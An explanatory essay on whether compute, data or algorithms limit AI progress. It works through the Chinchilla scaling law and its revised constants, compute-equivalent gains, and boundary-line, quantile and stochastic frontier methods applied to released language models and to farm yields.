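# What limits AI progress: inferring the limiting factor from released models and from controlled experiments

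## What it means for compute, data or algorithms to limit progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because developers train them with more computing power, give them more or better data, and find better algorithms. Most research on the balance between these inputs concerns large language models. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which researchers often approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. "Data" covers the amount and quality of training material. "Algorithms" covers methods such as the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the rule for splitting a budget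 between a larger model and a longer training run.

The three inputs have grown together. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. Capability has risen over the same period, so the record fits many explanations of what drove it.

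Forecasts of AI progress depend on what limits it. The research organisation METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent can complete at a given rate of success. Both that horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and showed that in this model the horizon must grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, a shortage of chips, power or money would slow gains in capability, but the shortage would matter much less if algorithms can advance without more compute.

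Policy also depends on which factor limits progress. Large training runs need data centres and electricity, which governments can observe, but better algorithms are harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues warn that, at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute would then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

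### One phrase, three questions

The claim that an input (compute, data or algorithms) "limits" AI progress can mean three things. It can mean that the input accounts for most of the improvement so far. It can also mean that giving a developer somewhat more of that input today, and no more of the others, would raise capability more than doing the same with either of the others. In the strictest sense, it means that the input is a bottleneck, so more of the others would achieve nothing without more of it.

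The input that contributed most to past progress can differ from the one that limits progress now. Suppose a laboratory's best model scored 30 out of 100 six years ago, and its best model today scores 70. Over that time the laboratory multiplied its training compute by a thousand, which added 25 of the 40 points. Better algorithms added 10 and better data added 5, so compute accounts for most of the past gain. But larger training runs have begun to bring smaller gains. The staff now estimate that doubling compute would add one point, a year's work on algorithms would add two, and doubling the stock of good data would add four. By these estimates, data is the limiting factor at the margin. No input is a strict bottleneck, because improving any of the three would still raise the score.

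Now suppose the example is the same, except that neither more compute nor better algorithms would raise the score at all without new data. Data is then a strict bottleneck, even though compute still accounts for most of the past improvement.

A strict bottleneck is always the most valuable input at the margin, but an input can be the most valuable even when more of the others would also help. Which input helps most also depends on whether the gain is measured per doubling or per dollar. If doubling the data costs $500 million and doubling the compute costs $50 million, the laboratory gets more points per dollar from compute, even though doubling the data adds more points.

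Economists usually measure how much an input limits progress with an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In the paper's account, whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how poorly one can substitute for another. In one example, two processes are both necessary and their compute requirements add, so 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. When the parts are equally efficient, a one-percent improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by about half a percent. When the second part is ten times as efficient as the first, the same improvement raises it by only about 0.09 percent. This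 figure falls toward zero as the second part improves further, because the first part has become the bottleneck.

Published claims about limits often address different questions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to improvements in language modelling between 2012 and 2023. That finding doesn't show what a developer should buy next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) projects that, on current trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of improvement. The constraint varies by domain, since models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats data as potentially "a friction but not a fundamental blocker",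 because developers may be able to turn compute into data through simulation and the recorded activity of AI agents. Data can therefore be scarce and expensive without being a strict bottleneck, as long as such substitutes work.

### A scaling law, worked through

For one narrow measure of capability, the marginal question has a numerical answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

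L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for a model of any size because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a finite number of tokens. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N or D grows.

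The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model-size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

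On these numbers, Chinchilla is "limited by data". The data term is roughly twice the model-size term, so an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, whereas a model of the same size with unlimited tokens would reach 1.77. In a more realistic comparison, doubling the parameters would cut the loss by 0.018 and doubling the tokens would cut it by 0.029. Either change would double training compute, which is about 6ND. A model is "limited by model size" when doubling its parameters would reduce the loss more than doubling its tokens. The best split of a fixed amount of compute is the one where the same small percentage increase in either parameters or tokens would reduce the loss equally, which happens when α times the model-size term equals β times the data term.

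"Limited by data" here refers to D, the number of tokens a model has processed, rather than the amount of text that exists. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, models saw nearly all of their data only once, so more tokens also meant more training steps and more compute. The developer of a data-limited model may have plenty of unused text but have used the compute budget for a larger model instead. Most large models before Chinchilla fit that description. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, used the same compute budget on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

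The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure and refitted the same equation, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The published values differed because the original fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team confirmed, and because the original paper rounded the exponents, which matters when they are applied to numbers in the trillions. The table applies both sets of constants to both models.

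| Model and constants | Model-size term | Data term | Loss saved by doubling parameters | Loss saved by doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Gopher, revised | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla, published | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Chinchilla, revised | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Gopher was short of data under both the published and the revised fit. Chinchilla was short of data only under the published fit. Under the revised fit, its parameter and data terms are nearly equal, so doubling either input reduces the loss by about the same amount. That makes sense because Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and the revised fit puts the optimum near 20, while the published fit implied about 70. The remaining gap between Chinchilla's two terms is too small to interpret, because Besiroglu and colleagues could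 read each loss off the figure only to within about 0.01, and both Gopher and Chinchilla are larger than any model in the data behind the fit.

So an optimiser stopping early can change the conclusion about which factor limits progress. In a summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues note that a popular blog post used the old constants to argue that developers might be "running out of data".

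The equation also has no symbol for algorithms. Hoffmann and colleagues held the method nearly constant, and a better architecture or a cleaner dataset would change A, B, E or the exponents. At any finite size, adding either parameters or tokens lowers the loss at least a little, so neither is a strict bottleneck. But if D stays fixed while N grows, the loss approaches E + B/D^β and further parameters reduce it by almost nothing.

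### Putting algorithms on the same scale

Comparing algorithms with compute requires a common unit, usually the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure it. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance, then apply the improvement at the same C and measure again. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved method would need to match the better result. The gain is C′/C.

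Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and it answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. With a new technique and the same compute, the model answers 70% correctly. The old method would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain, here 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the laboratory keeps the technique and triples its actual compute, effective compute rises to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the original amount. Compute contributed a factor of 3 and the technique a factor of 5, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for about 41% of the increase and the technique for about 59%.

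The gain from an improvement often differs between tasks, although the example keeps the arithmetic simple by assuming a gain of 5 everywhere. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many standard language tests. The gain can also change with the size of the training run. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, and a single number describes it only at one scale.

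Studies that report "algorithmic progress" usually have not measured algorithms directly. Ho and colleagues recorded each model's size, training token count, publication date and performance, then fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year. That yearly factor includes everything that made later models better at a given size and token count: new architectures and better optimisers, but also cleaner text, a better mixture of sources, or training material written by another model. The result is a remainder, much like the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain.

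For that reason, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the term "software progress" instead. Its writer, who is giving a personal view rather than the group's, thinks better data probably accounts for much of that progress. The essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If progress is divided only into compute and everything else, that saving counts as algorithmic.

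In many accounts of AI progress, data is not a separate factor. The number of tokens is part of compute, because training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The quality of the tokens is part of algorithms. A finding that algorithmic progress drove half of some improvement is therefore compatible with data quality having driven most of that half, or very little of it.

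### Watching and intervening

Evidence on all three questions comes from observational estimates and controlled ablations. Observational estimates use models that developers chose to build and release. Researchers fit either the average trend or the best results at each level of an input (a boundary fit), then infer what seems to drive capability. These estimates cover the largest and most important models, but nobody varied the inputs as an experiment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company typically sees how well its methods work in small trials before it decides how much compute to commit. If companies with better methods also train on more data, a researcher who cannot observe the methods will attribute their effect to the data. If good methods instead lead companies to use less data, the researcher will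 underestimate the effect of data. A controlled ablation avoids this bias by changing one component and holding the rest fixed, which makes the cause of any difference much clearer. For instance, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped activation functions, optimisers and other parts of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. However, their models had at most about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and an effect at that size may grow, shrink or vanish in a frontier model.

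### What researchers name when asked

Researchers inside the companies see evidence that outsiders do not, so their opinions are somewhat informative. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Possible constraints came up in 16 interviews, with compute named as a limiting factor in 11 and data in 5. One participant said human time was a key constraint for now, but would stop being one once models could judge their own answers well enough. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

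The interviewers asked what might hold back the automation of AI research, which is a narrower question than what limits AI progress in general. Participants also meant different things by a constraint. Some who named compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, which makes it an expensive input, while others had physical limits in mind. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement, and that is a claim about a strict bottleneck. A single coder judged how often each topic came up in interviews with the 25 people who accepted, out of 182 invited. Eleven mentions of compute against five of data is weak evidence that compute matters more, and the counts don't show which of the three questions each speaker had in mind.

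## How fitting the upper edge of the data can reveal a limiting factor

On a plot of test score against training compute, released models with the same compute often score very differently, because some developers had worse data, a worse architecture or less skill at post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant). Any of these could hold back a model that falls below the upper edge of the points. A model on the upper edge scores at least as well as any other released model trained with that much compute, so its score is less likely to be limited by bad data or methods and more likely to be limited by compute.

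A boundary fit is a curve along this upper edge. Where the curve rises, the best models with more compute scored higher. Where it is flat, even the best models scored no higher with more compute, so something else was presumably limiting their scores.

This only makes a limit plausible, because a better model than any yet built may be possible at the same compute. If every developer trains on much the same web text, a shortage of good text lowers the whole edge, and there is no model above it from which to learn the effect of better text.

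### Crops, acorns and firms

The reasoning began with plants. In the 1820s Carl Sprengel noted that a nutrient controls growth only where everything else is in good supply, and Justus von Liebig later popularised this as the law of the minimum. Miti, Milne and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts and quantification of yield gap using boundary lines. A review*, write the law as

y = k · min{f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, fₙ(xₙ)}

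Here y is the yield, k is the best attainable yield, and each f gives the fraction of k that one factor permits. If the factors vary widely across farms, the upper edge of a plot of y against x₁ traces k·f₁(x₁), the yield that x₁ would allow if no other factor limited it.

In 1972, R. A. Webb proposed fitting a line to that edge, using the weights and seed counts of 94 strawberries. Webb picked the edge points by eye. According to *Boundary Line Analysis*, a guide to software for the method, the colleagues who supplied the strawberry data were not convinced that it had a boundary.

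Miti and colleagues describe a study of Ugandan banana farms that shows how agronomists use the upper edge of the data to identify a limiting factor. The researchers fitted a separate boundary for each nutrient, pest and other factor they had measured. For each farm, they read off the yield that each boundary permitted and took the factor with the lowest permitted yield as the limiting one. The best yield in the area was 37 tonnes per hectare per year, and one farm produced 12. That farm's most limiting measured factor permitted 30, so that factor explained 7 tonnes of the 25-tonne gap, and unmeasured factors explained the other 18.

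Ecologists applied the idea using quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in economics in 1978. Cade, Terrell and Schroeder (1999) argued in *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles* that when an unmeasured factor is often the constraint, changes near the maximum estimate the measured factor's effect better than changes in the average. In their data on oak forests, canopy cover and the diversity of oak species had larger effects near the 90th to 95th percentile of the acorn crop than on its mean.

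Economists have also studied the upper edge of data, but to measure how far firms fall below it. Michael Farrell's *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency* (1957) compared firms with the best practice seen among other firms, instead of with an engineer's ideal. Someone looking for a limiting factor is interested in the edge's shape, but both uses require a way to draw the edge.

### Drawing the edge

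The simplest way is the maximum envelope. Sort the models by compute, keep the first, then keep each later model that beats all the earlier ones, and join the points. Data envelopment analysis, which Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced in 1978, does something similar with straight segments and can handle several inputs at once. In a common version, the analyst takes a model with input x₀ and score y₀, and looks for weights λᵢ on the observed models (none negative, adding up to one) that make φ as large as possible while

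Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ x₀ and Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ φy₀

Suppose the edge runs through a model with 10^22 FLOP that scores 20 and one with 10^24 FLOP that scores 30. If compute is measured on a logarithmic scale, averaging the two models with equal weights gives a point at 10^23 FLOP with a score of 25. A real model at 10^23 FLOP that scores 20 has φ = 25/20 = 1.25, so best practice would raise its score by a quarter.

Both envelopes assume that scores contain no noise, so one false score on the edge can move the line. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a public leaderboard where one variant of a small open model scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best variant of the same base model scored 0.36. The paper doesn't establish why, but leaked test questions or tuning to the test can produce such spikes.

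The maximum also depends on how many models there are. If compute had no effect, and scores at every level of compute followed the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 100 models would average 12.5 points above the mean, and the best of 10 only 7.7. Few developers can afford the largest training runs, so an envelope can level off at high compute just because there are fewer models there.

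Quantile regression avoids much of this by fitting a curve that a chosen share of models, τ, should fall below. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.98. For a model whose score is r points above the curve (negative if below), the pinball loss is

ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

The analyst picks a family of curves and adjusts the curve's parameters to minimize the pinball loss summed over all models. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to this total, and a model one point below adds 0.02. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.98 per point for each model above it and increases the loss by 0.02 per point for each model below it. The two effects balance when about 2% of the models are above the curve.

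In the example where compute has no effect, the 98th percentile is 10.3 points above the mean whether there are 10 models or 100, although ten models are too few to estimate it precisely. A single absurd score hardly matters as long as such scores make up well under 2% of the models in any range of compute. But quantile regression doesn't separate noise from real differences, so a lucky test result near the top still counts as ability. The choice of the 98th percentile over the 95th is also arbitrary. The fit also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhang and colleagues use an S-shaped curve that never falls and must level off somewhere, so a plateau is informative only if it lies within the range of the data.

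A stochastic frontier models noise explicitly. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt published the method in 1977, as did Meeusen and van den Broeck independently. The score of model i is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + vᵢ − uᵢ

where f is the frontier, v is noise that can push a score up or down, and u is inefficiency, which is never negative. The usual assumptions are that v follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵥ and that u follows the positive half of one with scale σᵤ. The combined error ε = v − u then has the density

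p(ε) = (2/σ) · φ(ε/σ) · Φ(−λε/σ)

where σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ², λ = σᵤ/σᵥ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal (this φ has nothing to do with the efficiency score above). The analyst chooses a form for f and finds the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. Noise alone would scatter the points evenly around f, while inefficiency produces a longer tail below, and the lopsidedness tells the two apart.

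A model can therefore sit above the frontier without pulling the whole line up to it, though very large outliers still distort the fit because normal noise makes them so improbable. A bigger drawback is that the basic version assumes inefficiency is unrelated to compute. The average model is then about 0.8σᵤ below the frontier at every level of compute, so the frontier has the same slope as the average trend and adds no information about the effect of compute. It can add information only if the shortfalls vary with compute, and the analyst has to model how they vary.

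Agronomists use a related method that assumes a hard ceiling. *Boundary line models for soil nutrient concentrations and wheat yield* (Lark, Gillingham and colleagues, 2020) assumes that yields would follow a normal distribution if the boundary did not cut them off, and then adds measurement error. The ceiling should leave points bunched just below it, and the analyst can check whether a model with a ceiling fits better than one without. This check is useful because an analyst can draw a line along the top of any scatter of points, whether or not a ceiling exists.

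### Two inputs, one edge

An invented example shows when an edge gives the right answer. Let a model's score depend on compute C and training tokens D through

score = min(10·(log₁₀ C − 20), 10·(log₁₀ D − 9))

Compute and data each set a ceiling on a model's score. Each ceiling rises by 10 points when its input grows tenfold, and the model's score is the lower of the two. A model with 10^22 FLOP and 10^10 tokens has a compute ceiling of 20 and a data ceiling of 10, so it scores 10 and data is its bottleneck. With 10^12 tokens and the same compute, the data ceiling is 30, so the model scores 20 and compute is its bottleneck.

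The table gives the best score at each level of compute in three imaginary industries. In one, developers use any number of tokens up to 10^12, which is all the text that exists. In the other two, tokens have no cap, but all developers increase them in step with compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling from compute | Best score if tokens never exceed 10^12 | Best score if tokens = C/10^11 | Best score if tokens = C/10^12 |
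|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 10^23 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

With the cap on tokens, the edge rises to 30 at 10^23 FLOP and then stays flat, which correctly shows that compute has stopped helping. Identifying the new constraint takes a second chart, with tokens on the horizontal axis. Its edge rises all the way to 10^12 tokens, where the data runs out, so tokens are the new constraint.

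When tokens equal C/10^11, the two ceilings are always equal and the edge never flattens. Each tenfold increase in compute then comes with a tenfold increase in data, and the edge rises 10 points. A tenfold increase in compute alone would add nothing, because the data ceiling would stay where it was. An analyst who charted only compute would wrongly attribute the whole gain to compute, although part of the gain is due to data.

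In the last column, data is the bottleneck for every model. Yet the upper edge still rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, as it would if compute were the only thing that mattered. A chart against tokens shows an equally straight edge, so we can't identify the bottleneck by comparing the two charts.

It is hard to separate the effects of training tokens and compute in language models, because training a model of fixed size on ten times the tokens takes ten times the compute. The two vary separately only when developers choose different model sizes for the same compute budget. If all developers follow the same rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and tokens, the data contains almost no information about which input matters.

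### Other causes of the same edge

So far the score has had a strict bottleneck. Replace the minimum with a sum:

score = 5·(log₁₀ C − 20) + 5·(log₁₀ D − 9)

Compute and data now substitute for each other smoothly, and more of either always helps. If tokens equal C/10^11, the best scores are again 20, 30, 40 and 50. The edge is the same as under the strict minimum, so no method of fitting it can distinguish the two cases, even though a tenfold increase in compute alone now adds 5 points.

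A flat edge is also ambiguous, because the factors may multiply. Miti and colleagues point out that a multiplicative law, y = k·f₁(x₁)·f₂(x₂), gives the same boundary as the law of the minimum. Suppose k is 30 and the compute factor rises by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0 at 10^20 FLOP to 1 at 10^23, and then stays at 1. Suppose the data factor rises in the same way from 0 at 10^9 tokens to 1 at 10^12. The best scores then match the capped column of the table under either law. But the two laws give different scores for a model with 10^22 FLOP and 10^11 tokens. Under the law of the minimum it scores 20, and raising either input alone does nothing. Under the multiplicative law it scores 13.3, which is below the edge, and a tenfold increase in either input raises its score to 20. None of the 64 crop studies in the review used the multiplicative law to interpret its boundary,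 although the reviewers consider that law more biologically plausible.

With tokens capped at 10^12, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues also levels off as compute grows. In noisy data, its edge would look like a strict data limit, even though the law has no strict bottleneck.

Unmeasured factors can also bend or tilt the edge. Cade (2003), in *Quantile Regression Models of Animal Habitat Relationships*, simulated 10,000 patches of land where a measured habitat variable raised an animal's numbers by 0.41 per unit, but an unmeasured factor weakened the effect. An ordinary regression that ignored the unmeasured factor estimated the effect at 0.20. Fitting the upper edge, at the 95th percentile, gave 0.35, which was much closer but still too low.

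Cade then reversed the interaction, so that the unmeasured factor strengthened the effect of the habitat variable, which on its own added only 0.01 per unit. The cloud of points had much the same spreading shape, but the lowest percentiles came closest to the true effect and the upper edge was the most misleading. Cade concluded that an analyst cannot tell from the data which kind of interaction is at work and has to know from elsewhere. In AI, poor data may waste compute, as in the first simulation, but a better algorithm may multiply what compute can do, as in the second. In that case the upper edge would show the value of compute to a developer with the best algorithms, which could be far more than a typical developer would get.

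In further simulations, the unmeasured factor weakened the habitat effect and tended to be high where the habitat variable was high. The fitted curves bent downward even though the simulated landscape had no ceiling, and they bent more strongly as the correlation between the factor and the habitat variable rose from 0.56 to 0.92. In AI data, an edge that levels off can therefore indicate that an unmeasured factor gets worse as compute grows.

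### The lower envelope of training curves

A researcher who can train the models, instead of collecting them, avoids many of these problems. One of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022 was a boundary fit of this kind, but to the lower edge of the data, because lower loss is better.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes an experiment with models from 70 million to more than 10 billion parameters, each size trained for four different lengths of time. The researchers smoothed each run's curve of loss against the compute used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count and the number of tokens it had seen. These lowest-loss points form the envelope. The researchers fitted power laws to them and found that the best model size and the best number of tokens each grow roughly as the square root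 of compute.

Under the revised constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, which model size gives the lower loss depends on the amount of compute. At 10^20 FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.55, and one with 10 billion has 2.86 because it has been trained on too few tokens. At 10^22 FLOP, the predicted loss is 2.24 for the smaller model and 2.14 for the larger one. The curves cross a little above 10^21 FLOP. Below that point, a developer with the larger model would gain by shrinking it and training on more text, while above it, a developer with the smaller model would gain by enlarging it.

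Taking the raw best is much safer here than with released models, because the researchers know the exact compute of each run, use shared methods and a shared source of data, and deliberately vary model size and tokens. The training schedule can still bias the comparison. Developers usually shrink the parameter adjustments toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so a long run looks worse at its halfway point than a run planned to stop there. Training each model size in separate runs of several lengths reduces this error. Like the fitted equation, the result covers only the split between parameters and tokens for one recipe.

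### What the inference needs

An analyst studying released models depends on the variation that developers happened to produce, whereas an experimenter can create it. Telling a compute limit from a data limit requires some models trained with much compute on few tokens and others trained with little compute on many tokens. Any other input that affects the score must also vary separately, including the quality of a developer's algorithms, which outsiders mostly cannot observe.

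Fitting the upper edge also requires enough good models near it. A 98th-percentile curve has about 20 models above it in a dataset of 1,000 but only about one in a dataset of 50, where the fit depends heavily on that one model. Models are scarcest at the highest compute, which is where people most want to know whether the curve is flattening.

Underestimating an input distorts the edge more than overestimating it. In the invented example, suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and plenty of data scores 40. If an outsider estimates its compute at 10^23, the model appears 10 points above the true ceiling and pulls the edge up. If the outsider estimates 10^25, the model appears well below the edge and changes little. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel, and they tend to raise the edge and blur any corner in it. Lark and colleagues assume in their model that the input is known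 without error, which is closer to the truth for soil tests than for outside estimates of a company's training run.

Finally, the population of models has to be stable. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the edge at the same compute, and that a family of models missing from the sample could lie above it. They look for such shifts by fitting the edge to one period and counting how many models in the next period exceed it. If well over 2% do, the edge has moved. Pooling several years without this check is risky because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so gains from better methods will look like effects of compute.

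In *Evaluating boundary line fitting approaches for detecting yield-limiting factors*, Miti, Milne and colleagues (2025) compared the inference with agronomic experiments on Ethiopian farms. Some plots received nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and others received all but one of these. The limiting nutrient was the one whose absence cut the yield most, provided the loss was larger than measurement error could explain. The team also fitted boundaries to data from 148 unfertilised plots in the same trials and identified a limiting factor for each plot.

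They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across their three datasets, the different ways of fitting the edge generally agreed with one another, with kappa above 0.4, but kappa between the boundaries and the trials was below 0.2. Some of that gap may come from the small sample and from trials too noisy to single out one factor. Even so, agreement among the fitting methods was not evidence that the methods had found the factor that mattered in the field.

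## What boundary fits on released models have found

Zhang and colleagues fitted their 98th-percentile curves to about 5,000 language models with existing test results and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. Most of the existing results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, which closed in March 2025. The compute axis shows only the base model's pretraining compute, so hundreds of post-trained variants of one base model can share a position on it. The curve therefore shows roughly what the best post-training gets out of a given base model.

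The table gives the score on each curve at 10^24 FLOP. A developer with that much compute and competitive methods could hope to approach these scores but would rarely beat them.

| Test | What it covers | Curve at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
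| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |

To fill in the last column, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then three quarters ending in March 2025. They checked each period's curve against the next period's models. On the four stable tests, at most 4% of the newer models scored above the older curve, compared with the intended 2%. On MATH Level 5, too many scored above it, especially in the earliest comparison.

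### How much compute explains

Zhang and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with a flat line that ignores compute. They measured calibration error, the average distance between the share of later models below each boundary and the intended 98%. The error was 2.2 percentage points for the curve and 3.6 for the flat line, so knowing a model's compute helps predict how high its score could go.

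These two numbers are a poor measure of how much it helps. A line drawn at a perfect score, which no model could exceed, would have a calibration error of 2 points and would beat both. The pinball loss is more informative, because it also penalises a line for being too far above the models. On later models it averaged 0.00623 for the flat line and 0.00493 for the curve, a reduction of about a fifth. A more flexible curve did about as well (0.00492), so the S shape probably isn't limiting the improvement. The reduction is modest for the input that supposedly sets the ceiling, and it includes the effect of anything else that grew along with compute.

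The average also hides differences between tests. In Zhang and colleagues' fit to frontier models, including closed ones, scores on GPQA's hardest subset rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock olympiad qualifying exam did not.

Post-training accounts for some of these differences. Base models scored close to the curve for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Base models also had more cases where a larger training run produced a lower score than a smaller one, whereas the upper edge of the post-trained models rose much more steadily. Some of that steadiness is statistical, since a high percentile of many variants is less erratic than a single model's score. Still, a low base score in mathematics is evidently a poor predictor of the score a developer could reach by post-training that model.

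### What a stable or a rising curve means

If the best score at a fixed amount of compute stays the same while developers keep trying new methods, compute may be limiting scores. If the best score rises, something other than compute has improved. In mathematics, that could be better post-training, better data, or practice on questions close to the test. Zhang and colleagues tested for such practice by checking whether models released after a 2025 mathematics exam did better on it than their scores on an older test predicted. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), so a modest amount of such practice is still possible.

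A different kind of test supports the idea of a ceiling for knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor institution. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning and has to store them in its parameters. Among 100 open models, accuracy at a given parameter count rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend of rising capability per parameter described in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) would have predicted 1.29 points a month. Li accepts that models have come to need fewer parameters for reasoning, but finds no such change for storing facts.

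That would explain a stable curve on MMLU-Pro better than on BBH or MUSR, which mostly test reasoning. Li's ceiling also comes from the number of parameters, so training the same model on more text raises compute without raising the ceiling.

### Could a quarterly comparison detect progress?

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given score threefold each year, roughly the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language modelling from 2012 to 2023. Over one quarter, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.3, the fourth root of 3. On a logarithmic compute axis, this moves the curve by about 0.12 of a tenfold step.

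Whether anyone would notice depends on how widely models scatter. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a figure for this. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. If efficiency follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is log₁₀(41)/2.56, or 0.63 of a tenfold step. The share of new models above the old curve is then

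1 − Φ(2.05 − Δ/0.63)

where Δ is the shift in tenfold steps, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 2.05 is the number of standard deviations that puts 2% of models above the line.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Share above the old curve after a quarter | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3-fold | 3.1% | 10% |
| 6-fold | 4.0% | 21% |
| 10-fold | 4.9% | 32% |
| 60-fold | 8.9% | 78% |

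A threefold yearly gain would therefore put 3.1% of models above the curve instead of 2%, and the curve would still count as stable. A quarterly comparison would fall outside the 2-point band only if the gain reached about sixfold a year.

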